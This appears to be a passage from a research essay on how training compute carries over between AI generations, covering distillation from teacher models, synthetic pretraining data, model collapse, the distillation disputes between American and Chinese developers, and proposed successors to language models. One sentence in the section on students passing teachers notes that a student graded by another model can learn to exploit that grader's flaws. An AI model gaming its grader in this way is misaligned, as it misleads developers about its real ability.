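*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's second round of instruction tuning used 804,745 examples. For about 600,000 of them, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question from the checkpoint from the first round of RL and kept only the correct ones. When no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. The other 200,000 or so covered subjects such as writing and translation, and many came from V3's instruction-tuning data. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, 92% of them on maths and code.

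Creating R1's instruction-tuning data took only about an eighth as many chip-hours as training R1 itself. DeepSeek used that data to transfer the results of an RL stage to V3-Base's original weights.

Earlier models also helped DeepSeek check and score answers. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote programs that generated test cases for programming problems, and DeepSeek kept the cases that caught faulty human submissions. V3 judged pairs of answers to general requests, and DeepSeek used 66,000 of these pairs to train a reward model. Both uses let earlier compute influence which answers earn a reward, although neither puts a teacher's answers into the student's training text.

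DeepSeek also describes an unplanned transfer from earlier models. It trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but it found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. Nobody has published an estimate of the effect. R1-Zero was trained from V3-Base without worked solutions, but V3-Base's pretraining data may have included some written by another company's model.

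The leak also makes S harder to measure, because S is defined for a newcomer with no data from the old models, and a recent copy of the web includes such data. To measure S properly, an experimenter would have to use only text from before chatbots became common.

### A small RL bill after a large teacher

Epoch AI estimates that the RL behind Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.7% of the figure for R1-Zero. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the training that came before the RL. The team started from Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, and selected questions at the edge of its ability. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini then wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each, which produced more than 1.4 million examples totaling 8.3 billion tokens. Phi-4 trained on 16 billion tokens from this set, or about two passes through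 it. By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, this training took 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than 30 times as much as the RL.

The RL that followed lasted 90 steps, with 64 maths problems per step and eight attempts at each. That is about 46,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. This training raised the AIME score by more than 10 points, and further steps added nothing. Microsoft chose the stopping point by the AIME 2024 score, so the gain may be overstated. AIME 2025 is a more reliable test, because its questions appeared after Microsoft had finished the training data. On that test, Phi-4-reasoning and its RL-trained version scored about as well as the full R1 and more than 50 points higher than Phi-4.

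The teacher's text saved a great deal of chip time. In supervised training, the student doesn't have to write long answers, so training can run about as efficiently as pretraining. At 30% of peak speed, training on 16 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100-hours, while R1-Zero took 101,000 hours on similar chips. R1-Zero uses 2.6 times as many weights per token, but even after adjusting for that, the difference is about 30 times. However, the 1,200 hours don't include the time o3-mini needed to write the examples or the compute OpenAI had used to train o3-mini.

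Epoch AI therefore warns against inferring the compute behind a reasoning model from its test scores. It gives another example, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Nvidia trained on R1's output before starting its own RL.

R1-Zero reached a similar level in mathematics without a teacher, so a teacher's solutions help a model learn to reason but are not required. However, Phi-4 is much smaller than V3-Base, and Microsoft did not report how well Phi-4 would have done with RL alone.

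The teacher's strength mattered. In Microsoft's trials, o3-mini was about as good a teacher as R1 at medium effort and consistently better at high effort. At high effort it also taught the student to write longer answers, so part of the gain requires extra compute each time the student model is run.

### Rewriting the web for pretraining

Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, while post-training uses billions. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes two ways of producing synthetic text at pretraining scale. A model can write about a given topic from its own knowledge, or it can rephrase an existing page. The first method passes on what the model learned in pretraining, including its errors and gaps, while the second takes its facts from the page.

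*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested both at Meta by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-weight model produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages as polished prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters from keywords. The researchers then measured how well each trained model predicted held-out text from many sources.

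Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone did notably worse. A mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. The benefit of synthetic text seemed to shrink in larger models. That would matter a good deal at the frontier, but the largest model in the study had only 3 billion weights.

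DatologyAI reports a similar speed-up for a model with 8 billion weights, which needed 23 billion tokens of the company's mixture to match training on 180 billion tokens of web text. The company sells data preparation, and the web text it used for comparison was only lightly filtered. The speed-up was 7.7 times over that web text and 2.7 times over Nvidia's rewritten text, the strongest public synthetic set in the comparison.

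By the 6 FLOP rule, training on the 157 billion tokens saved would have taken 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even if a model of the same size had generated all 23 billion tokens, that would have taken only about 5% as much compute.

The rewriting model can be very small. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens at Hugging Face. They trained each student on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 tests. The table shows the results when different sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model turned web pages into maths problems.

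| Weights in the rewriting model | Score of a student with 1.2 billion weights | Score of a student with 6.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| 1 billion | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| 4 billion | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| 12 billion | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| 27 billion | 14.8 | 16.7 |

The smaller student scored 13.8 when it trained only on a well-filtered web collection. A larger rewriting model made little difference above 1 billion weights. Kang and colleagues found no reliable gain above about 8 billion weights, and DatologyAI found little gain above 3 billion.

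Niklaus and colleagues then used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to generate 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, generated by a 70-billion-parameter model, had taken about 352,000 H100-hours.

Rewriting therefore passes on very little of a frontier model's compute. The small model changes the form of the text, and the knowledge comes from the people who wrote the pages. DatologyAI's results support this. Plain summaries of web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia, a dataset that a larger model wrote from topic prompts, which suggests the benefit came from having more information per token.

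Some of the measured gain may come from the rewritten text resembling the tests. Niklaus and colleagues point out that tables with questions raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points, but students trained on rewritten text did worse than those trained on web text on two tests of common sense. Their training runs were also about 700 times shorter than DeepSeek's for V3-Base.

Commercial developers use the technique anyway. Nvidia rewrote two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC collection, according to Niklaus and colleagues. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rephrased text or benefiting from it. Microsoft pretrained Phi-4 partly on large synthetic datasets designed to teach reasoning.

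### Whether each generation can improve the next base

Some people expect synthetic data to create a loop. A reasoning model would write better pretraining text, the text would produce a better base, and RL on that base would produce a stronger reasoning model with less compute. If this worked repeatedly, the gains from compute used in the later stages would accumulate in each new base, and changing the base would lose almost none of them.

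The rewriting experiments are a reason to doubt this loop, because a much stronger model did not produce better pretraining text. The loop would have to rely on text that the web lacks, such as long, correct solutions to hard problems.

Developers so far have little synthetic data compared with the text they use for pretraining. R1's 4.3 billion tokens of examples equal about 0.03% of the text used to pretrain its base model. DeepSeek would have needed nearly 350 times as many tokens to fill a tenth of that pretraining run. It had fewer than 90,000 questions with checkable answers for RL, and many solutions to the same question soon become repetitive.

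Models can write new questions as well as answers. Microsoft had a model rewrite a web question that asked for a proof about a triangle. The new version gave side lengths and asked for a numerical answer, which a program can check. Adding such questions to Phi-4-reasoning's training raised its scores on past AIME exams by 3 to 10 points.

The published pretraining experiments cover a single round, in which one model writes training data for another. Their results are consistent with each better teacher giving a one-time improvement. Showing that models continue to improve as each generation teaches the next would require a large-scale test over several generations, and no developer has published one.

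### Model collapse

Repeated rounds could also make models worse. In experiments that Shumailov and colleagues published in Nature in 2024, each model trained on text written by the one before. Later models were worse, and rare kinds of content disappeared first. Researchers call this model collapse.

Sampling alone can remove rare phrases from synthetic data. Suppose a phrase appears once per million tokens in human writing, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million tokens. There is a 37% chance that the phrase never appears. If it doesn't, a second model trained only on that text has no examples of the phrase to learn from, and no later model in the chain will recover it.

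The standard reply is that developers can keep human text in the mixture. In a simple model of the process, let v be the share of the original variety that survives, let each round of copying keep a fraction k of it, and let r be the share of human text in each training set. Then

vₙ₊₁ = r + (1 − r)·k·vₙ

With k = 0.9 and no human text, 35% of the variety is left after ten rounds. If a share r of the text is human, the remaining variety v never falls below r / (1 − (1 − r)k). That limit is 91% when half the text is human, and v stays above 52% when only a tenth is. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a steady supply of real text limits a loss that would otherwise continue with each round.

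Experiments at larger scale mostly agree with the reply. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rephrased text, but their textbook mixtures showed the pattern that the theory of collapse predicts. This difference is plausible because rephrased text is based on a human-written page, while the textbooks were written from keywords. Niklaus and colleagues found that students trained only on rewritten text did worse than those that also had original pages, by two points for step-by-step tutorials and 0.1 for maths problems. When they varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat web text alone, and the best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic.

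They also found a kind of collapse within a single round. When the open model Qwen3 turned web pages into maths problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2, a model of similar size, produced 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen3's, yet students trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. SmolLM2's instruction tuning had included rewriting, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

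A developer can control the share of human text in her training data only if she can tell it from model output. DeepSeek's experience suggests that some model output gets in whether or not she wants it, and its share probably rises each year.

### Whether students can pass their teachers

As in the Atari experiments, a student that only imitates its teacher has little reason to become better than it. The RL-trained version of Phi-4-reasoning did exceed o3-mini's ordinary score on AIME 2025, but only when Microsoft gave it many parallel attempts at each question, and so more inference compute than the teacher had.

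Tasks with checkable answers give the student model information that its teacher lacks. A program that tests code can reject the teacher's mistakes and reward solutions the teacher would rarely find. Students can therefore surpass their teachers most easily in mathematics and programming. In writing or open-ended advice, the answers are usually graded by another model, whose flaws the student can learn to exploit.

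A developer also gets less information from a teacher's text than from its weights. Suppose that after "She put the kettle" a teacher gives "on" a probability of 0.6, "down" 0.3 and "away" 0.1. Its text contains only one of these words, so the student trains on that word alone. With the weights, the developer can run the teacher once on the phrase to compute all three probabilities, then train the student to match them, as QDagger does with a teacher's probabilities for each action. Estimating the 0.1 to within 0.03 from text alone would take about 100 samples of the next word.

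*Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from the French company Mistral, describes how ordinary supervised training on reasoning text left the 3-billion-weight model brittle and repetitive, with some answers that never ended. Mistral then trained it to match the probabilities of its larger Magistral Small 1.2. The answers became shorter, and the RL that followed was more stable. Mistral had access to those probabilities because it owned the larger model. A company that queries a rival's model usually sees only text, and sometimes not the full reasoning.

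### The distillation disputes

American developers now treat their models' answers as worth protecting. In 2025, after the release of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had moved from copying written-out reasoning to longer pipelines that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and preference training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

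Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says distillation is a legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models, but objects that rivals can use it to gain abilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

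The dispute has since grown. The US National Security Agency issued an advisory on 8 September, and American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Anthropic now names seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's report, attributes 151 million exchanges to one operation by Alibaba.

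These are accusations by interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it names and has long supported export restrictions on China. Computer Weekly notes that American developers themselves face accusations of training on other people's data without permission. The disclosures also don't measure how much the accused models improved, so they don't show how much compute distillation replaced.

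Phi-4-reasoning's 1.4 million examples were enough for a large gain in mathematics. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, DeepSeek allegedly had 150,000 exchanges with Claude, about a tenth as many, and MiniMax allegedly had 13 million, about nine times as many. Many of these exchanges may have been much shorter than o3-mini's solutions, and DeepSeek's allegedly included requests for Claude to grade answers, which could help to train a reward model. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If so, MiniMax expected a stronger teacher to make a stronger student, as Microsoft had measured with o3-mini.

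## Proposed methods that would not start from a pretrained language model

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers still depends on the human text the teacher was trained on. Several well-known researchers want to avoid that dependence by building systems that learn from video, from their own actions or from puzzles, without starting from a language model. If one of these methods replaced language models, developers would keep their chips and much of their know-how but almost none of their weights, so the compute spent on pretraining would no longer carry over.

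So far, these methods have worked on games, puzzles and simple robot tasks. None does as wide a range of work as language models do, so the case for them depends partly on precedent, mainly the Go program AlphaGo.

### Predicting the world in the abstract

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who worked for many years at Meta, founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop world models, which he thinks should replace language models. World models are networks that predict how a situation will change, so that a robot can compare the likely results of several actions before it moves. The company launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*, and raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM.

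A world model could predict every pixel of the next video frame, but much of a frame is unpredictable and irrelevant. A film of a road includes thousands of moving leaves that no driver needs to track, and i-SCOOP explains that a model that tries to generate all such detail can waste most of its capacity. LeCun's design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes its predictions about a summary of the frame. An encoder E turns each frame into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor P takes the embedding of the present frame x and an action a, and predicts the embedding of the next frame y. In its simplest form, training minimises

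L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR

where the first term is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual embedding. Without the second term, the encoder could cheat by turning every frame into the same numbers, say (0, 0). The predictor would then always be right and the model would have learned nothing. R prevents this by penalising embeddings that bunch together, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

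LeCun developed LeWorldModel with colleagues at Meta and the Montreal institute Mila. French Tech Journal describes it as the first JEPA to train stably from raw pixels with only two loss terms. It has about 15 million weights and plans 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained networks. This speedup is in inference on small control tasks, so it doesn't show how much compute a general system would need.

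The larger experiments still pretrain a model and then train it further on a smaller dataset. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could plan simple pick-and-place movements in laboratories it had not seen. The robot stage used less than 0.01% as much video as the first stage, so V-JEPA 2 has its own pretrained base, and a forecaster who expected this method to win would have to start a new compute count for video pretraining. VL-JEPA, a later model from the same line of research, reused layers of Meta's Llama language model for its predictor.

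AMI Labs has no product yet. The newsletter article *The Billion-Dollar Bet on 'World Models'* reports that the company will devote its first year to basic research and expects industrial products to take years.

### Learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that developers are running out of human data that would improve their models. Silver led the development of AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning (RL). They expect agents to improve mainly by acting, observing the results and adjusting, over months or years. Rewards would come less from a person's opinion of each answer and more from measurable outcomes, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant.

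The essay's best recent example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started from human data. AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. DeepMind first pretrained its network on code and mathematical text. The system then began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more through RL. The essay's claim that experience will come to outweigh human data is compatible with using human data at the start.

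Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the announcement by its investor Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" with "No pre-training. No imitation." It would learn everything through its own actions, from basic movement to scientific discoveries. Fortune (2026) reports that the London-based company was formed in November 2025 and appointed Silver a director in January 2026.

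According to NVIDIA, which is designing training systems with the company, Silver thinks researchers have largely solved the easier problem of building systems that know what people already know. A superlearner would not use that solution, so it would have to rediscover this knowledge before it could add to it. Nobody has published an estimate of S, the compute this would take. NVIDIA's announcement describes plans but no results.

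The company would use existing AI hardware, though with some difficulty. Engineers are starting on NVIDIA's current Grace Blackwell systems and will be among the first to try the next generation, Vera Rubin. An RL system has to act, observe, score and update in tight loops, which strains memory and the links between chips. NVIDIA says the work may also need new network designs and training algorithms.

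### Very small networks trained only on puzzles

Two small networks attracted attention in 2025 because they solved puzzles that much larger language models could not. Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million weights, which start at random values and are trained on about a thousand examples of one kind of puzzle. It has two modules, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly, and it revises its answer many times before stopping.

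The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau developed at Samsung, has 7 million weights and uses a single two-layer network for both jobs. It keeps a draft answer y and a scratchpad z for each puzzle x, and repeats two steps:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times, then y ← f(y, z)

Training penalises errors in the draft, y, after each round, so the network learns to improve a flawed draft. Because it reuses the same few layers, the network has the depth of a much larger one but very few weights.

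Both models were tested on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. François Chollet designed the test, and the non-profit ARC Prize runs it.

| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1, developer's figure | ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's hidden puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's hidden puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40% | 32% | 2% |
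| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 40% | 6% |

ARC Prize also tested which parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model accounted for its performance. An ordinary transformer of similar size did about as well, so the two-speed design contributed little. Much of the performance came from training the model to revise its answers repeatedly and from extra training puzzles made by recolouring and rotating the originals. The model learns a separate code for each puzzle, so it can attempt only puzzles whose worked examples it has trained on.

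These networks show that S can be tiny for a narrow ability. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the Tiny Recursive Model for ARC-AGI-1 in about three days on four H100s, or roughly 300 chip-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. But a network trained on Sudoku cannot solve ARC puzzles or write text, and language models have since passed these ARC scores by a wide margin. Neither network started from pretrained weights, but both rely on human work, because people designed the puzzles so that a solver could learn each rule from a few examples.

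### Searching for programs

Chollet favours program synthesis and co-founded a company, Ndea, to pursue it. A program-synthesis system searches for a short program that turns each example input into the right output, then runs that program on the new input, whereas a neural network stores a skill in its weights. A correct program is exact and works on inputs of any size, and a few examples may be enough to identify it.

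The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 100 basic operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "fill the enclosed area", there are 10¹⁰ programs of five steps. Chollet proposes using a neural network to suggest which operations look promising. If it narrows each step to five operations, only 3,125 programs are left to try.

The program that won the first large ARC competition, in 2020, searched combinations of hand-written operations without a neural network and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples, which solved about half of a public set. This method changed how answers are found but still relied on the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. A model trained only on synthetic puzzles could guide the search without that compute,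 but it would have to learn which operations are worth trying without having read any code.

### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Of the people cited here, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects the sharpest break from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that developers are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

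Byrnes's evidence that such a learning algorithm exists is the human cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections and consists of about 100 million repeating units. The design has to fit in a small genome, and evolution made few changes between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and modern humans. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets, which nobody needed on the savannah. Nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, and Byrnes concedes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories and that the simulations built on them are toys.

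He also thinks it would learn differently. A language model that sees people say something in a certain context will tend to say the same in that context. A person who hears a puzzling remark says "huh?" and tries to work out what it meant. Byrnes points to deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, whereas a language model trained on text with no grammar would not start producing it. (Groups of untrained software agents have developed small vocabularies in simulated worlds, but these are a long way from a human language.)

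If Byrnes is right, the carry-over ratio from language models is zero. The new system might still read books, as people do, but it would not use any existing model's weights. The argument from the cortex supports the existence of such an algorithm much better than it supports his claims about how little compute it will need or how soon someone will find it. He says it will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, but that he doesn't really know.

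| Proposal | Weights it would reuse | Data | Know-how | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World models | Few or none | Video and sensor recordings | Transformers and large-scale training | GPUs |
| Learning from experience | None, in Silver's version | Generated by the system itself | Large-scale RL | GPUs, under a different load |
| Tiny recursive networks | None | Puzzles people have written | Standard network training | A handful of GPUs |
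| Program synthesis | A language model, if one suggests the programs | Puzzles, and perhaps existing code | Search and deep learning | GPUs and ordinary processors |
| Brain-like algorithm | None | Experience, including reading | Neuroscience, some machine learning | Far less than developers already own |

### The argument from AlphaGo

Many supporters of these ideas appeal to the same piece of history. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

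1. AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved through RL.
2. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, left out the human games and became stronger.
3. Language models also begin by imitating people, through pretraining, and then improve through RL.
4. So a future system will leave out the human text and become stronger than language models.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo on about 30 million positions from human games before it played against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, started from random weights. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

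It is less clear that removing the human games made AlphaGo Zero better. DeepMind also gave it a newer type of network, merged two networks into one and simplified the search, and these changes account for a large part of the gain. DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games alone. The copy was stronger at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within a day. The human games were therefore worth at most about a day of self-play. That is a modest head start in a three-day run, and a developer could easily do without it.

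In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Seungwook Han, Jyothish Pari and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the human games. On a small 9×9 Go board, they compared a player trained by RL from random weights with one trained first to imitate games by the top 100 players and then by RL. During RL, they kept the second player close to its imitation-trained version with a penalty like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The player trained from random weights won 66% of games when the penalty was weak (a coefficient of 0.1) and 92% when it was strong (0.5).

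The penalty held the second player back. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both players could end up equally good. They think developers need the penalty for language models, because a model trained without it drifts into gibberish that happens to score well. But R1-Zero, whose reference copy DeepSeek kept updating, moved a long way from its base model without producing gibberish.

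### Why Go is a favourable case

The step from Go to language is the weakest part of the argument. A game of Go takes place entirely inside the computer, under rules that fit on a page, and the final position determines the winner. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move. At roughly 200 moves a game, its 4.9 million games required about 1.5 trillion simulated positions, about 50,000 times as many as the human games had supplied. Nobody can simulate a business negotiation or a drug trial that fast, or score the result as exactly.

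Self-play also solves the exploration problem that blocks RL on free text. When two copies of an untrained network play each other, one of them wins, so half of the players get a reward from the very first game. As the network improves, its opponent does too, and the task always has the right difficulty. (The difference is not in the number of attempts. R1-Zero made slightly more of them than AlphaGo Zero played games in its three days.)

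Results are already mixed in more complicated games. OpenAI Five needed no human games, but its designers shaped its rewards by hand. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II from almost a million human games before it began RL, and versions trained without human data were far weaker in tests.

Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances, resembles language use more closely than Go does. Researchers at Meta trained a player from scratch in 2021 and found that its style of play did not fit with players trained on human games. They concluded that self-play alone might not be enough. Unlike a Go player, who can win with strange moves, a Diplomacy player also has to fit in with the others. A system that invented its own language would have the same trouble with people. Much of what users want from a language model, such as knowledge of the law or of what a colleague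 meant by an email, is a fact about humans that self-play would not reveal.

The precedent of AlphaGo Zero is strongest for fields that resemble games, such as formal mathematics and some programming, where a computer can check the work. A system in these fields might plausibly learn without human examples one day. Open-ended work lacks the conditions that made AlphaGo Zero possible.

### Reward-based pretraining and the case for keeping language models

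Han and colleagues partly agree, calling RL from scratch on natural language infeasible. Their curriculum of synthetic tasks would therefore begin with a much smaller set of tokens, for example in logic games with randomly generated rules, and gradually add tokens and difficulty. To move to language, a developer would keep the network's middle layers, where Han and colleagues expect the reasoning skill to be, and retrain the layers that read and write tokens. A separate memory would store facts, and the network would process only a small amount of text at a time so that it could not rely on accidental patterns.

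Under this plan, the system still needs human text to learn facts and language, but it trains on that text later. The existing text collections would carry over. The compute used to pretrain today's models would not, and developers would probably need to use part of that amount again for the later text stage.

Their evidence on language models is indirect. In one test, they taught a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to recognise perpendicular vectors. The model scored 89% on new questions before this training, 93% after RL alone and 80% after instruction tuning followed by RL. Both trained versions had the same pretraining, so the result suggests that instruction tuning on bare answers can hurt performance, but it doesn't measure any harm from pretraining.

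Another of their results counts against the claim that pretraining traps a model. In an obscure programming language with only eight commands, GPT-4o produced a correct program for printing two letters at most 13% of the time, while o1 managed 64% to 71%. If o1 started from the same base as GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis claims, then RL on top of pretraining was enough to find much of an ability that seemed missing. But o1 sorted a list of five numbers correctly only 1% of the time.

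People who expect language models to remain a component have several replies. Han and colleagues themselves report that knowledge and reasoning may be too entangled to separate. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup may be reasoning about heat or only remembering what people do. Han and colleagues also concede that RL has to generate its data as it goes, which could become too expensive as models grow, and that skills learned on badly chosen synthetic tasks may not transfer.

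A more commercial reply is that developers rarely have to choose between pretraining and a new method. Nearly any learning method can be combined with imitation, and a company will try adding a promising new component to its best language model because that gives useful results sooner. Early neural networks for machine translation and speech recognition were added to older systems for the same reason. If developers combine the two, pretraining keeps its value for years after the new method appears. Byrnes expects such hybrids to do no better than language models because he thinks imitation is the wrong foundation. His view would gain support if a system without pretraining did something the hybrids could not.

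### Hardware left over from the old method

After a reset, past training compute loses its value, but developers still have the chips. If a new method needs much less compute than developers can already supply, they can scale it up at once. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang.

Its size is easy to express. If the largest affordable run is C, the new method needs S, and budgets grow by a factor g each year, the overhang is worth

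log(C/S) / log g

years of growth. Take Ruth and Owen's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for C, with fourfold annual growth. If S is 10²³ FLOP, the developer has 6.6 years of growth in hand on the day somebody discovers the method. Owen's estimate of 10³⁰ gives −5, which is his five-year wait.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, uses the overhang to argue that needing a new method does not make powerful AI remote. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up and would not have to repeat that work. Alexander estimates the wait for a new discovery with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The probability that it lasts another s years is t / (t + s). Transformers are nine years old, so the chance that something equally important arrives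 within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. He dates deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within about five years.

The rule uses only the age of the current method and ignores the number of researchers in the field. It is a reasonable correction to the idea that a new method must be decades away. Alexander also expects little disruption, because developers would try new methods only when language models stopped improving with scale, and progress would then resume from roughly the same place at roughly the same rate.

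### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes expects progress to speed up enormously instead. He guesses that a system with human-level ability at human speed would need about one gaming GPU for both training and use, and about a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. The largest run that finished that year, GPT-4's, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 30% of peak would do that much computation in less than an hour. At the 1% of peak that DeepSeek's chips achieved for R1-Zero, the cluster would take a little over a day.

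Byrnes also expects training from scratch to adult level to take perhaps two weeks. If one chip learns at human speed, fitting 20 years of learning into two weeks takes about 520 chips in parallel. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that, so he is pessimistic about regulating the technology by monitoring data centres. In his scenario, big data centres matter mostly after training, when they could run hundreds of millions of copies.

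Having the chips would not make the change sudden if researchers still needed years to improve the algorithm. Byrnes thinks going from the first impressive results to superhuman ability would take them 0 to 30 person-years, and at most about two calendar years. He compares this to AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. Getting a self-taught player to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more than extra training.

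Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) supports this with the history of language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations and could explain less than a tenfold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attribute less than another tenfold to innovations they did not test. These results point to fewer separate, time-consuming inventions than the 22,000-fold estimate seems to imply.

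Byrnes traces much of the remainder to the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with scale. Suppose transformers were N times as efficient at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. The usual measurement would show a tenfold improvement between those years even if nobody had changed the algorithm. Byrnes concludes that it usually takes researchers fairly little time to get close to the best a method can do, and that a new method would not need a long series of improvements that slowed it down.

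### Why the jump might take years

Byrnes does not defend his compute estimate in the essay and says it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain is computing. Even if the estimate is right for the finished algorithm, the first working version is likely to be much less efficient. If it needed 1,000 times as much compute, only the largest developers could train it, their progress would be visible, and the existing data centres would matter a great deal. At fourfold annual growth, compute budgets take about five years to grow 1,000-fold, although better algorithms would probably close some of the gap sooner.

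Byrnes challenges his critics to name an ingredient that would take a long time to obtain, and without which a method could do impressive things but not reach superhuman level. Efficiency is a reasonable candidate, since a system that is expensive and slow to learn could still be valuable at a few tasks. The brain may also combine many tricks that each help somewhat, since evolution works by small steps and keeps the useful ones. Researchers might find half of them and have a useful system that still falls short of human ability. Byrnes answers that a brain-like system missing essential parts would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until it was nearly finished.

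The history of Go supports both sides. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after about 36 hours of training. But like OpenAI's Rerun, this short run came at the end of a long project. DeepMind's team already knew how to combine neural networks with search, and Go programs had taken years to climb from strong amateur to champion level.

Byrnes's own figures for language models also leave room for a slow start. He estimates why a small model called nanochat could match GPT-2, seven years older, at about one six-hundredth of the cost:

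| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering for the particular chips and setup | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

Excluding hardware, the gain is a hundredfold, and people took seven years to find it. A hundredfold saving equals 3.3 years of growth at fourfold a year. Byrnes would remove the factor for data, because he expects the new method not to depend on it, and he thinks experiments that use little compute would speed up finding the rest. A brain-like algorithm may not depend on data, but the other proposals would need data or environments that spare chips can't supply. A world model needs recordings of the physical world, and RL from experience needs environments rich enough to learn from, which people have to build and test.

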